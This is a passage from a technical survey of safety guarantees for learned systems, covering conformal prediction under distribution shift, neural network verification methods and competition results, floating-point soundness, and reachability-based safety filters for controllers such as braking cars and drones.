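This gain reduces the amount of labelled data an engineer has to collect. If no weight exceeds 4, an engineer can guarantee 95% coverage for 95% of calibration samples with 1,100 cases, whereas a Hoeffding-type bound needs 9,600. All these figures apply to known weights. Errors in estimated weights can reduce coverage further, by up to the total variation distance between the true deployment distribution and the one the estimated weights imply.

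Robust conformal prediction replaces the assumption of covariate shift with a limit, called a radius, on how far the data distribution moves. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves, for its own use of the method, that a total variation distance of $\rho$ lowers coverage by at most $\rho$. At a distance of 0.1, a 90% guarantee becomes 80%. Restoring the 90% would mean aiming for 100%, which only the set of all answers can achieve. Radii in other distances can require smaller corrections. In *When Environments Shift* (2026), a study of safe planning, the threshold rises from $q$ by an amount that depends on the radius, which widens the sets. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) bounds the loss of coverage by Wasserstein terms for the change in inputs and the change in the labelling rule, so this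 method too needs a separate assumption about the labelling rule.

Measured coverage is often much higher than the guaranteed minimum. *C-GRPO* (2026), a method for training language models with conformal thresholds, calibrated a 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems with a target of 88%. The model's coverage stayed well above the theoretical minimum even on graduate-level science questions. This supports the guarantee only modestly, because a total variation distance of 0.5 between the calibration and deployment data would lower the minimum to about 38%. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) calibrate on deployment data labelled by the model itself. This recovered part of the lost coverage on three image datasets but produced larger prediction sets. In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive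 to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) assume that deployment changes only the proportions of known subgroups, and report reliable coverage for image and language models.

Without some such restriction, prediction sets face the same limit as learners. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) proves that a method with no deployment labels and no assumption about how labels relate to inputs must, in the worst case, output sets with an average size of at least $(1-\alpha)K$ for $K$ classes. With 1,000 classes and a 90% coverage target, that is 900 labels. A procedure that ignores the input can meet the target with the same average size by listing all 1,000 labels for a random 90% of inputs and none for the rest. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for sets that must be useful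 and reliable for every class separately.

If people label 500 randomly chosen deployment cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a new bound that holds until the data change again. Its margin is 6.8 points at 99% confidence, which is less than the ten-point loss that a total variation distance of 0.1 can cause, and calculating it requires no estimate of any distance.

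## Bounding a network's outputs over a whole set of inputs

A statement about every input in a set needs no assumption about how the inputs are distributed. Because a trained network's weights are fixed and known, a program can try to prove such a statement mathematically. Researchers call this task neural network verification and the programs verifiers.

Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, state the problem with two sets: an input set $D$ and a set $U$ of unsafe outputs. The network $f$ is safe if no input in $D$ produces an output in $U$:

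$$f(D) \cap U = \emptyset, \qquad f(D) = \{f(x) : x \in D\}.$$

Here $f(D)$ is the network's reachable set. Most verifiers compute an over-approximation $O \supseteq f(D)$ instead. If $O$ and $U$ are disjoint, the network is safe. If they overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may lie in a part of $O$ that the network never reaches. Testing can refute safety by finding one input whose output is in $U$, but failing to find one, even in a million samples, does not prove safety.

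### What an ACAS Xu property asserts

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that uses 45 small networks. Each network takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Katz, Barrett and colleagues specified ten properties for these networks in *Reluplex* (2017).

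Property 3 asserts that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards this one, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". The input set $D$ is a box:

- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet;
- direction within 0.06 radians of straight ahead;
- relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, which is nearly head-on;
- own speed of at least 980 feet per second, and the other aircraft's at least 960.

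The unsafe set $U$ contains every output in which the score for "clear of conflict" is no higher than any of the other four scores. In contract terms, $D$ is the assumption and staying out of $U$ is the guarantee.

### A network small enough to do by hand

The networks in this section mostly use the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones by zero. Take one input $x$ in $[0, 1]$ and two such units:

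$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5).$$

The output rises with $x$ until $x = 0.5$ and then stays at 0.5, so the true range is $[0, 0.5]$. Suppose the safety property is that $y$ never falls below $-0.1$.

Interval arithmetic computes a lower and an upper limit for each value in the network instead of a single number. The first unit's output lies in $[0, 1]$. The second unit's input lies in $[-0.5, 0.5]$, so its output lies in $[0, 0.5]$. The lower limit of $y$ is the first unit's smallest output minus the second's largest, and the upper limit is the first's largest minus the second's smallest, which gives $[-0.5, 1]$. This interval contains the true range, but it also contains $-0.3$, so it does not settle whether the property holds. The interval is too wide because the method ignores that both units receive the same $x$. An output of $-0.5$ would need $x = 0$ in the first unit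 and $x = 1$ in the second.

Splitting the input at 0.5 recovers some of that information. For $x$ in $[0, 0.5]$, the second unit gives 0 and $y$ lies in $[0, 0.5]$. For $x$ in $[0.5, 1]$, the first unit lies in $[0.5, 1]$ and the second in $[0, 0.5]$, so $y$ lies in $[0, 1]$. The combined range for both halves is therefore $[0, 1]$. Its upper limit is still twice the true maximum, but its lower limit of 0 is enough to prove that $y$ is never below $-0.1$.

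### Exact splitting

An exact method tracks the set, usually as a polytope (a region with flat faces). A layer's weights map one polytope exactly to another. At each ReLU unit, Yang and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the unit's input is never negative on the set, the set stays the same. If the input is never positive, that coordinate becomes 0. If the input takes both signs, the program cuts the set where the input is 0 and treats each part separately.

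On the small network, the first unit needs no cut and the second needs one, at $x = 0.5$. To the left of the cut, $y = x$, with range $[0, 0.5]$. To the right, $y = x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$. The union of the two ranges is exactly $[0, 0.5]$.

Each unit can at most double the number of pieces, so $n$ units can produce up to $2^n$. For the 300 ReLU units of an ACAS Xu network, that bound is about $10^{90}$. The real count is far smaller when there are few inputs. The 50 units in the network's first layer each make one flat cut through the five-dimensional input space, and together they divide it into at most 2.4 million regions, compared with $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) combinations of signs. Yang and colleagues also use a quick over-approximation to discard pieces that are certainly safe, which made their analysis five times faster than exact analysis alone and used half the memory. Exact pieces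 also let a program trace each unsafe output back to the inputs that cause it, which is useful for retraining.

### Zonotopes, star sets and linear relaxation

Cheaper methods keep track of how quantities depend on one another but avoid cutting. A **zonotope** writes every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, each between $-1$ and 1. The input becomes $x = 0.5 + 0.5\varepsilon_1$, and the second unit receives $z = 0.5\varepsilon_1$. When a unit's input ranges over $[l, u]$ with $l < 0 < u$, its output lies in a strip between two parallel lines of slope $\lambda = u/(u-l)$:

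$$\lambda z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \lambda z - \lambda l.$$

A new noise term covers the width of the strip. Here $\lambda = 0.5$, so the second unit gives $0.125 + 0.25\varepsilon_1 + 0.125\varepsilon_2$, and

$$y = 0.375 + 0.25\,\varepsilon_1 - 0.125\,\varepsilon_2.$$

The values range from 0 to 0.75. The two occurrences of $\varepsilon_1$ partly cancel, which cannot happen with intervals, and the property follows without a split.

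A **star set** also writes quantities as a centre plus multiples of shared variables, but it can constrain those variables with any list of linear inequalities. In exact mode, each cut adds an inequality such as $z \ge 0$. In relaxed mode, the unit's output $b$ must lie in the triangle $b \ge 0$, $b \ge z$, $b \le \lambda z - \lambda l$, which is the smallest region with flat sides that contains the ReLU curve. On the small network the triangle gives $[0, 0.5]$. Each bound requires solving a linear program (the minimisation of a linear function under linear inequalities), whereas a zonotope needs only a sum of absolute values.

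**Linear relaxation** keeps just one line above each unit and one below, and works backward from the output. For the lower bound on $y$, replace the second unit by its upper line, $0.5z + 0.25 = 0.5x$, which gives $y \ge 0.5x \ge 0$. For the upper bound, any line $\alpha z$ with $0 \le \alpha \le 1$ lies below the ReLU curve, so

$$y \;\le\; x - \alpha(x - 0.5) \;\le\; 1 - 0.5\,\alpha.$$

The bound is 1 with $\alpha = 0$, 0.75 with $\alpha = 0.5$, and the true value of 0.5 with $\alpha = 1$. Every choice of $\alpha$ gives a valid bound, so a program can search for the best one by gradient steps, as in training a network. The verifier α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, does this on graphics processors for all units at once.

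All these relaxations lose precision with each successive layer. Yang and colleagues note that for large input sets or complex networks, the computed region can become too loose to be useful.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines relaxation with splitting. The verifier computes a bound and, if the bound doesn't prove the property, splits the problem in two and repeats the process on each part. It stops when it has proved the property for every part or found a real counterexample.

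To prove $y \le 0.6$ on the small network with plain intervals, a program can repeatedly halve the input range until it has nine pieces. The interval $[0, 0.5]$ needs no further splitting. To the right of 0.5, a piece of width $w$ has an upper bound of $0.5 + w$, so the program needs eight pieces of width 0.0625 there. This method suits networks with few inputs. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving each of them once would create $2^{3072}$ boxes.

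For such networks, verifiers split on the units instead. If the second unit is on, $y$ is exactly 0.5. If it is off, $y = x$ and $x \le 0.5$. A bound that ignored this last condition would still be 1, because $x$ ranges up to 1. For any multiplier $\beta \ge 0$, however, $\beta(0.5 - x)$ is not negative on this branch, so

$$y = x \;\le\; x + \beta(0.5 - x),$$

and $\beta = 1$ gives 0.5. This multiplier is the β in α,β-CROWN. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, use the same condition to shrink the input region, here from $[0, 1]$ to $[0, 0.5]$, before computing further bounds.

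Once a branch has fixed every ReLU unit as on or off, the network is linear on that branch and the answer there is exact. Branch and bound on a ReLU network therefore always reaches an answer given enough time, but in the worst case it visits all $2^n$ on/off combinations of the $n$ units.

| Method | Bounds on $y$ for $x$ in $[0,1]$ | Exact for every ReLU network? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | $[-0.5, 1]$ | No |
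| Intervals, input split at 0.5 | $[0, 1]$ | No |
| Zonotope | $[0, 0.75]$ | No |
| Linear relaxation, best slope | $[0, 0.5]$ | No |
| Star set, relaxed | $[0, 0.5]$ | No |
| Polytopes or star sets with exact splitting | $[0, 0.5]$ | Yes |
| Branch and bound on units | $[0, 0.5]$ | Yes, given enough time |

Results from the latest annual competition for verifiers show the value of branching. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then applies linear relaxation with optimised slopes, but never branches. On the ACAS Xu networks, SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold, while the three best tools, all of which branch, proved all 139.

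### Why the exact problem is NP-complete

*Reluplex* (Katz et al.) proves that deciding whether a ReLU network can reach an unsafe output is NP-complete. A correct "yes" therefore has a short proof, which is a list of the units that are on. Fixing that list makes the network linear, so a linear program can find the unsafe input quickly. NP-completeness also means that a method that is fast in every case would provide fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

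For the other half of the claim, it is enough to disguise a known hard problem as a question about a network. In 3-SAT, the task is to choose true or false for $v$ variables so that each of $c$ clauses, such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$", contains at least one true part. Write true as 1 and false as 0. The unit

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - x_1 - x_2 - (1 - x_3)\big)$$

gives 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Let the first output $y_1$ be 1 minus the sum of these units over all clauses. It reaches 1 only if every clause holds.

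A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so a second output has to rule these out. For $x$ in $[0, 1]$, the expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ equals the smaller of $x$ and $1 - x$, which is 0 only at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. Let $y_2$ be the sum of this expression over all variables. An input with $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$ then exists exactly when the formula has a solution. The network has one hidden layer with $c + 2v$ units.

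Relaxation also fails on this construction. For the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$, the upper line is $x$ itself, so the relaxed network allows $x - x = 0$ for every $x$. The relaxation therefore allows 0.5 as well as 0 and 1, and only branching removes such false solutions.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. The competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them within the time limit.

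### Inferring the precondition

A verifier needs someone to supply $D$. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, start from the desired output and infer a precondition for it. Their tool runs the network on many examples and records the values of the units in one layer, or just whether each is on or off. It then trains a decision tree to predict from this record whether the output has the desired property. Every path in the tree that ends in a group of uniformly good examples becomes a rule

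$$\forall x:\; \sigma(F_l(x)) \Rightarrow P(F(x)),$$

where $F_l(x)$ is the state of layer $l$, $\sigma$ is the condition along the path and $P$ is the desired property. On the small network with the property $y \ge 0.5$, the tree would learn the condition "the second unit is on", which is correct for every $x$ above 0.5.

Prophecy infers the rule from examples, then tries to prove it in a separate step. For a classifier, it sends the solver Marabou one query per competing class, to search for an input on which that class scores higher. The search covers a box around the examples that fit the rule. If Marabou finds a counterexample or runs out of time, Prophecy fixes the layer's values to those of a single example, and if that also fails, it fixes the input as well. The last query must succeed but covers only one input, so how much a proof covers depends on the stage at which it succeeded.

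Gopinath and colleagues tried the tool on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. One rule for the digit 5, with conditions on the last layer, fitted 4,332 training images. On separate test images, it was right every time it applied and covered 78% of the relevant cases. A rule for the digit 2, with conditions on the layer before, was right 95% of the time and covered 18%. An engineer can check a rule's conditions while the system runs by reading the units' values, but can't tell from them in advance which weather or lighting will satisfy the rule.

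### What verifiers solved in 2026

The 2026 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) had 13 tools. Its main track contained 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 92%. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, solved 79%, and NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, solved 78%. A year earlier, α,β-CROWN had solved 2,575 instances in a main track with fewer benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

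| Networks | Parameters | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Aircraft taxiing controller with image generator | 203,000 | 60 | 100% |
| Digit classifier with generated distortions | 342,000–855,000 | 72 | 100% |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 62% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

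For ACAS Xu, some of the original checks took days or never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 cases within the limit of 116 seconds each. *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* is a worked example of the check in MathWorks' engineering software. The property is false in 47 cases, but not all of these are faults, because the competition checks the first four properties on all 45 networks, including some that Katz and colleagues had exempted.

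The table also shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 instances change only a single pixel, so most of the network's units stay on or stay off. Training also affects difficulty. One benchmark uses image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. The best of them for changes of up to 2/255 per colour value classifies 83.5% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove its answers both correct and robust for 66.0% of the test images. Even so, 5% of 60,000 such checks over six networks exceeded the 1,000-second limit. The competition drew 60 instances from these checks, including 36 that had taken more than 100 seconds or run out of time, and α,β-CROWN solved 63% of the 60.

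The overall 94% does not apply to an engineer's own network, because participants propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which to include, and some benchmarks leave out easy cases on purpose. Some positive answers are also not proofs. For networks too large for its star sets, NNV, from Vanderbilt University, falls back on conformal prediction, which gives only a probability. The tools also differ in ways the ranking does not show. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a study of earlier verifiers, found that the best ones strongly complement one another, each solving instances that others miss. In 2026 the two leaders solved almost the same share of most benchmarks, but α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of the 45 properties of traffic-sign networks and Vibecheck only 22.

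Small pixel changes leave out most effects of light and weather, so the runway camera needs a different kind of input set. Two of the benchmarks put a second network, an image generator, in front of the one under test. In the taxiing benchmark, the inputs are the aircraft's offset, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The generator turns these four numbers into a picture, and the controller responds to it. α,β-CROWN proved 59 of the 60 properties and refuted one. The digit benchmark treats a shearing distortion in the same way, which turns one kind of distribution shift into an input set. A proof covers every picture the generator can produce from the input set, so it applies to a real photograph only if the photograph is one of those pictures.

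Other input sets cover very small physical changes. In a benchmark on indoor robots, the camera moves by about 0.01 mm or turns by 0.00025 degrees.

### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the design behind current language models, are much harder to bound than ReLU networks. A ReLU unit has a single bend, whereas a transformer's attention step multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, then applies further curved functions. If the two quantities range over intervals of widths $p$ and $q$, the best linear bounds on their product can be off by $pq/4$. Doubling both widths therefore quadruples this error, which widens the range of inputs to the next layer.

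The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they classify only about 60% of their images correctly. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with another component. The property to prove is that changing each colour value by up to 1/255 never alters the answer. α,β-CROWN proved this for 123 of 200 cases. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proving all 200, but some of those proofs may be false. The benchmark leaves out images for which an attack had found a counterexample, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

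For text, the competition includes the safeNLP benchmark, which concerns chatbots that must recognise medical questions or questions about whether they are human. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters sorts the result. Each input set is the smallest box around the points produced by several rewordings of a sentence. The verifier checks whether the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. The two leading tools solved all 1,080 instances, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The proofs cover only the classifier, not the language model that supplies its inputs, and a new rewording of the same sentence may fall outside the box.

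None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe contains a network that generates text. They cite the NeuralSAT team's *ZonoGPT* (2026), which is described in its subtitle as a step "towards" a method for large GPT models. No comparable record of solved instances exists for the language models people use, which have billions of parameters.

### Real numbers and the numbers a computer uses

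Most verification methods reason about exact real numbers, but the network that runs in the aircraft uses floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round after every operation. An extreme example shows the danger. Consider

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 2^{24}) - 2^{24}, \qquad x \in [0.5, 1].$$

Over the real numbers, $y = (x + 2^{24}) - 2^{24} = x$, so a verifier can prove $y \ge 0.5$. In the usual 32-bit floating-point format, neighbouring numbers just above $2^{24}$ are 2 apart, so $x + 2^{24}$ rounds back to $2^{24}$ and the computer returns 0 for every input in the set.

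Ordinary networks have smaller weights and much smaller rounding errors, which matter only when an output lies close to the edge of $U$. Verifiers and attacks both search for such outputs. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one type of hardware and satisfied it on another. They scored the results both strictly and with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. With the tolerance, more counterexamples counted as valid and contradicted other tools' proofs, and NNV's number of wrong answers rose from 0 to 19.

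Allowing a tolerance on the constraints changes the problem, because it slightly enlarges the unsafe set, and a property that holds exactly can then fail. The 2026 rules therefore required every counterexample's input to satisfy the original specification exactly and its output to be recomputed with one fixed version of the software. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool that reported the counterexample kept its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline cases reproducible but does not settle which answer is right.

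The simplest remedy in the verifier is to round outward, moving each lower limit down and each upper limit up. With intervals, the result then also contains the running network's output, as long as the network performs the same operations in the same order and precision. PyRAT's developers state that their tool is sound for floating-point numbers on ordinary processors, but they do not extend this claim to the graphics processors it uses for large networks.

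Another remedy is to prove a stronger property that leaves a margin for rounding error. In 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error of a sum of $n$ products is at most about $n \cdot 2^{-24}$ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order of addition. An engineer can carry this error through the layers and require the proof to hold with a margin at least as large as the result. In the example above, a single addition can be off by about 1, so requiring this margin would have exposed the problem.

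Verifiers can also contain programming errors. One 2026 benchmark contains networks with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. NeuralSAT gave 8 wrong answers on the benchmark's 60 instances, and α,β-CROWN gave one. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but trusting a claim that none exists means trusting the verifier's code. Several groups are therefore developing verifiers that produce proofs a separate program can check, and the organisers' long-term goal is to require them.

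## Keeping a safe fallback policy within reach

In reachability analysis, as the 2016 agenda uses the term, a learned controller may act freely as long as a known conservative policy can still bring the system to safety. Whether the policy can do so depends on the system's state and on the engineers' assumptions about the world.

### Braking on a wet road

Suppose a car drives towards an obstacle at 20 m/s, and the conservative policy is to brake as hard as possible. A car with speed $v$ and deceleration $a$ stops after $v^2/(2a)$ metres, so it needs 40 m on a dry road that allows 5 m/s² and about 67 m on a wet road that allows 3 m/s². A car 50 m from the obstacle is therefore safe on the dry road, with 10 m to spare, but on the wet road it would hit the obstacle at 10 m/s even if it braked fully at once.

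If the engineers assumed a dry road, the fallback might not engage until the gap had shrunk to 40 m. On the wet road, the car would then hit the obstacle at 12.6 m/s. Discovering the water would prevent the collision only if it happened while the gap was still at least 67 m.

### A game against the disturbance

The braking distance is easy to calculate because the best action is obvious. For systems with more complicated motion, engineers use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which simultaneously finds the best action and the states from which that action can keep the system safe. For this method, the agenda cites Lygeros, Tomlin and Sastry (1999), on controllers for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, and Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), on reachable sets in continuous games.

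Let the state $s$ change according to $\dot{s} = f(s, u, d)$, where $u$ is the control and $d$ is a disturbance within stated limits. A margin function $m(s)$ is negative exactly when the system has failed. For the car, the state is the gap $r$ and the speed $v$, and the margin is $r$. The control $u$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the available braking that the car uses. The disturbance $d$ is the deceleration the road allows, between 3 and 5 m/s². Until the car stops, $\dot{r} = -v$ and $\dot{v} = -ud$.

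The method treats safety as a game. One player chooses the control to keep the smallest future margin as large as possible, and an opponent chooses the disturbance to make it as small as possible. The opponent may react to the control but cannot foresee it. The value function is the smallest margin between time $t$ and a final time $T$ if both play perfectly:

$$V(s,t) = \inf_{d}\,\sup_{u}\,\min_{\tau \in [t,T]} m(s_\tau).$$

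If the value is zero or more, some control avoids failure until $T$ against every permitted disturbance. If it is negative, the opponent can force a failure. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, give the equation that determines $V$, together with its terminal condition:

$$\min\Big\{\, m(s) - V,\;\; \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{u}\min_{d}\; \nabla V \cdot f(s,u,d) \Big\} = 0, \qquad V(s,T) = m(s).$$

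The terminal condition holds because, with no time left, the smallest future margin is the present one. A program starts from this condition and computes the value backward in time. The first term in the braces keeps the value from exceeding the present margin. The second term keeps the value constant along an optimally played run until the run reaches its smallest margin.

For the car at 50 m and 20 m/s, the values are as follows.

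| Time left | Value if the road allows 5 m/s² | Value if it may allow only 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50 m | 50 m |
| 1 s | 32.5 m | 31.5 m |
| 2 s | 20 m | 16 m |
| 3 s | 12.5 m | 3.5 m |
| 4 s | 10 m | −6 m |
| 7 s or more | 10 m | −16.7 m |

With a horizon of only three seconds, the analysis would have classified the car as safe on both roads. Once the horizon is long enough for the car to stop, the value no longer depends on time. With the wet road permitted, the value is $V = r - v^2/6$. Substituting this into the equation turns the second term into $-v + (v/3)\,u\,d$. The opponent's best choice is $d = 3$ and the best reply is full braking, $u = 1$, which makes the term 0, as required.

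The safe set contains all states with $V \ge 0$, which for the car means $r \ge v^2/6$. This calculation works backward from failure to the states that lead to it, unlike the runway calculation, which worked forward from a set of starting offsets.

### The switching rule

With the value function in hand, the rule for combining the two controllers is short. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, write it as

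$$u = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{learned}}(s) & \text{if } V(s) > 0,\\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(s) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \pi_{\text{safe}}(s) = \arg\max_u \min_d\, \nabla V \cdot f(s,u,d).$$

Inside the safe set, the learned controller may do anything, including accelerate towards the obstacle. At the boundary, the safe policy takes over and keeps the value from falling. Because motion is continuous, the system can't leave the set without crossing the boundary, so the guarantee holds however well the controller is trained, even while it is still learning. Engineers can therefore train the controller for performance alone.

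A real controller acts at intervals, so it needs some margin when it switches to the fallback. At 20 m/s, a car that checks its state ten times a second covers 2 m between checks, so it should switch while the value is still above 2 m, or earlier if it might be accelerating. Pessimism about the disturbance also makes the controller switch earlier than necessary. A car that always allows for a wet road starts braking at 67 m even on dry roads, where 40 m would be enough.

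The fallback must also be safe, and stopping is sometimes unsafe. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) gives three examples: a robot that brakes abruptly may spill a hot drink, one that drops what it is holding may hurt someone, and one that freezes mid-motion may lose its balance.

### Grids, and networks in place of grids

The usual way to solve the equation is to store $V$ on a grid. With 100 points per dimension, the car's two variables need 10,000 cells. Six variables need $100^6 = 10^{12}$ cells, which take up four terabytes at four bytes each, and the program must update them all at every time step. Bansal and Tomlin put the practical limit at about five dimensions. Coarse grids had reached seven, but numerical errors quickly built up. A freely flying drone has twelve variables: three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation. *Online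 Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) describes a real-time solver for graphics processors. Faster hardware helps with small problems, but each added dimension still multiplies the number of cells by 100.

DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network $V_\theta(s,t)$. No correct values are available to train it on, so the network is trained to satisfy the equation instead. The loss measures how far the left side of the equation is from zero at randomly drawn states and times. At the final time, it also measures the gap between $V_\theta$ and the known margin $m$. Without this second term, a constant function could bring the loss to zero. Training starts at the final time and gradually works backward, so that the known values spread to earlier times.

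The safe policy depends on the gradient of $V$, and the gradient of a ReLU network is constant on each linear piece. DeepReach therefore uses sine activation functions, which represent gradients better. Bansal and Tomlin applied it to a collision problem with nine state variables and a narrow-passage problem with ten.

The network's output is an approximation, and a low average loss does not limit the error at any particular state. An error that puts the boundary 5 m too close to the obstacle is enough to cause a crash. *DeepReach*'s follow-up, *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions* (2023), found no existing method that could accurately verify such sets in high dimensions.

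Simulation can give a statistical bound instead. An engineer draws $N$ random states with $V_\theta > \delta$ and simulates the learned safe policy from each. If no run fails and $(1-\epsilon)^N \le \beta$, then with confidence $1-\beta$ the policy fails from less than a fraction $\epsilon$ of these states. For $\epsilon = 0.1\%$ and 99% confidence, the engineer needs 4,603 runs. If some runs fail, the engineer raises $\delta$ and tests again on fresh states, dividing $\beta$ among the rounds. The bound covers only the disturbances in the simulation, and finding the worst disturbance is as hard as the original problem.

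A proof is also possible without the exact value function. The proof only has to show that the set $V_\theta \ge 0$ contains no failures and that, everywhere on its boundary, some control keeps $V_\theta$ from falling under every disturbance. (The gradient must also be nonzero there.) The set may be smaller than the true safe set, but the system can stay inside it. Verifiers could in principle check both conditions, although the number of boxes to check grows quickly with dimension.

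### Barrier functions, Simplex and shields

A function with these properties is a **control barrier function**, usually written $h$. Filters based on it typically correct the learned action gradually instead of switching at the last moment. They require

$$\dot{h} \ge -\gamma h$$

for some rate $\gamma > 0$ and choose the action closest to the learned controller's proposal that satisfies this. For the car on the wet road, take $h = r - v^2/6$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ per second. At 20 m/s, the filter leaves the car alone while the gap is above 107 m. At 100 m it requires a deceleration of at least 0.5 m/s², and at 67 m the full 3 m/s². The switching rule would do nothing until 67 m and then brake fully. Barrier functions need no grid, but someone has to find $h$, and Bansal and Tomlin point out that this can be hard when the control or the disturbance has limits.

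The **Simplex architecture**, an older and simpler design, pairs a complex high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. A decision module switches to the simple controller before the system leaves the region where that controller works. This region need not be the largest possible safe set. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) defines a region of this kind by simulation. A state is recoverable if the backup policy avoids failure for $H$ steps and ends in a set where it stays safe indefinitely, such as standing still. The filter accepts a proposed action only if the next state is recoverable.

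If the motion is fully predictable, the backup policy never leaves the recoverable set. After one step of the backup, the remaining $H-1$ steps are the same as before, so they avoid failure, and the one additional step starts in the set where the backup stays safe forever. Checking whether a state is recoverable takes only one simulation per decision, which is much less computation than solving a game, but the resulting region can be much smaller. A backup policy that brakes at only 2 m/s² needs 100 m to stop from 20 m/s, so the filter would intervene at that distance.

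Before accepting each action, predictive safety filters search for a safe plan covering the next few steps, so they do not depend on a single backup policy. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) recommends similar lookahead for language models that plan over several steps. Many guardrails for these models check each token or step separately, and may detect an unsafe result only after the model has committed to it.

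A **shield** uses a finite model of the system. A program searches the model for all states from which some choice of actions can satisfy a logical rule forever, such as never entering an occupied crossing. The shield then blocks every action that leads outside this set. It can handle rules about the order of events, which a single margin function cannot easily express. Its guarantee depends on how accurately the finite model represents the system, and if a continuous system is divided into cells, the number of cells grows in the same way as the number of grid points.

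### Learning the disturbance bound from data

All these guarantees depend on the stated limits of the disturbance. The safe set may be tiny or empty if the limits are too wide, and the guarantee is false if they are too narrow. *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Fisac and colleagues, 2014) describes a way to learn the limits from measurements. Fisac and colleagues developed this approach further with experiments on small four-rotor drones.

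Their model describes only vertical flight. The state is the drone's height and vertical speed, and the disturbance $d(s)$ is any vertical acceleration that the model leaves out. The drone must stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m. Subtracting the predicted acceleration from the measured one gives a sample of $d$ at the current state. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a whole function from scattered samples, turns these samples into an average $\bar{d}(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$ at every state. The analysis then uses the 95% range

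$$\bar{d}(s) - 1.96\,\sigma(s) \;\le\; d(s) \;\le\; \bar{d}(s) + 1.96\,\sigma(s).$$

The range for $d(s)$ is wide where the drone has rarely flown and narrows as data arrive. Recomputing the safe set took about two seconds in one experiment, but can take minutes or longer on other systems. New measurements may contradict the old range before the computation finishes, so the drone keeps updating the probability that $d(s)$ lies within the range at its current state. When that probability drops below a threshold, the safe policy takes over, even if the drone is far from the boundary of the safe set.

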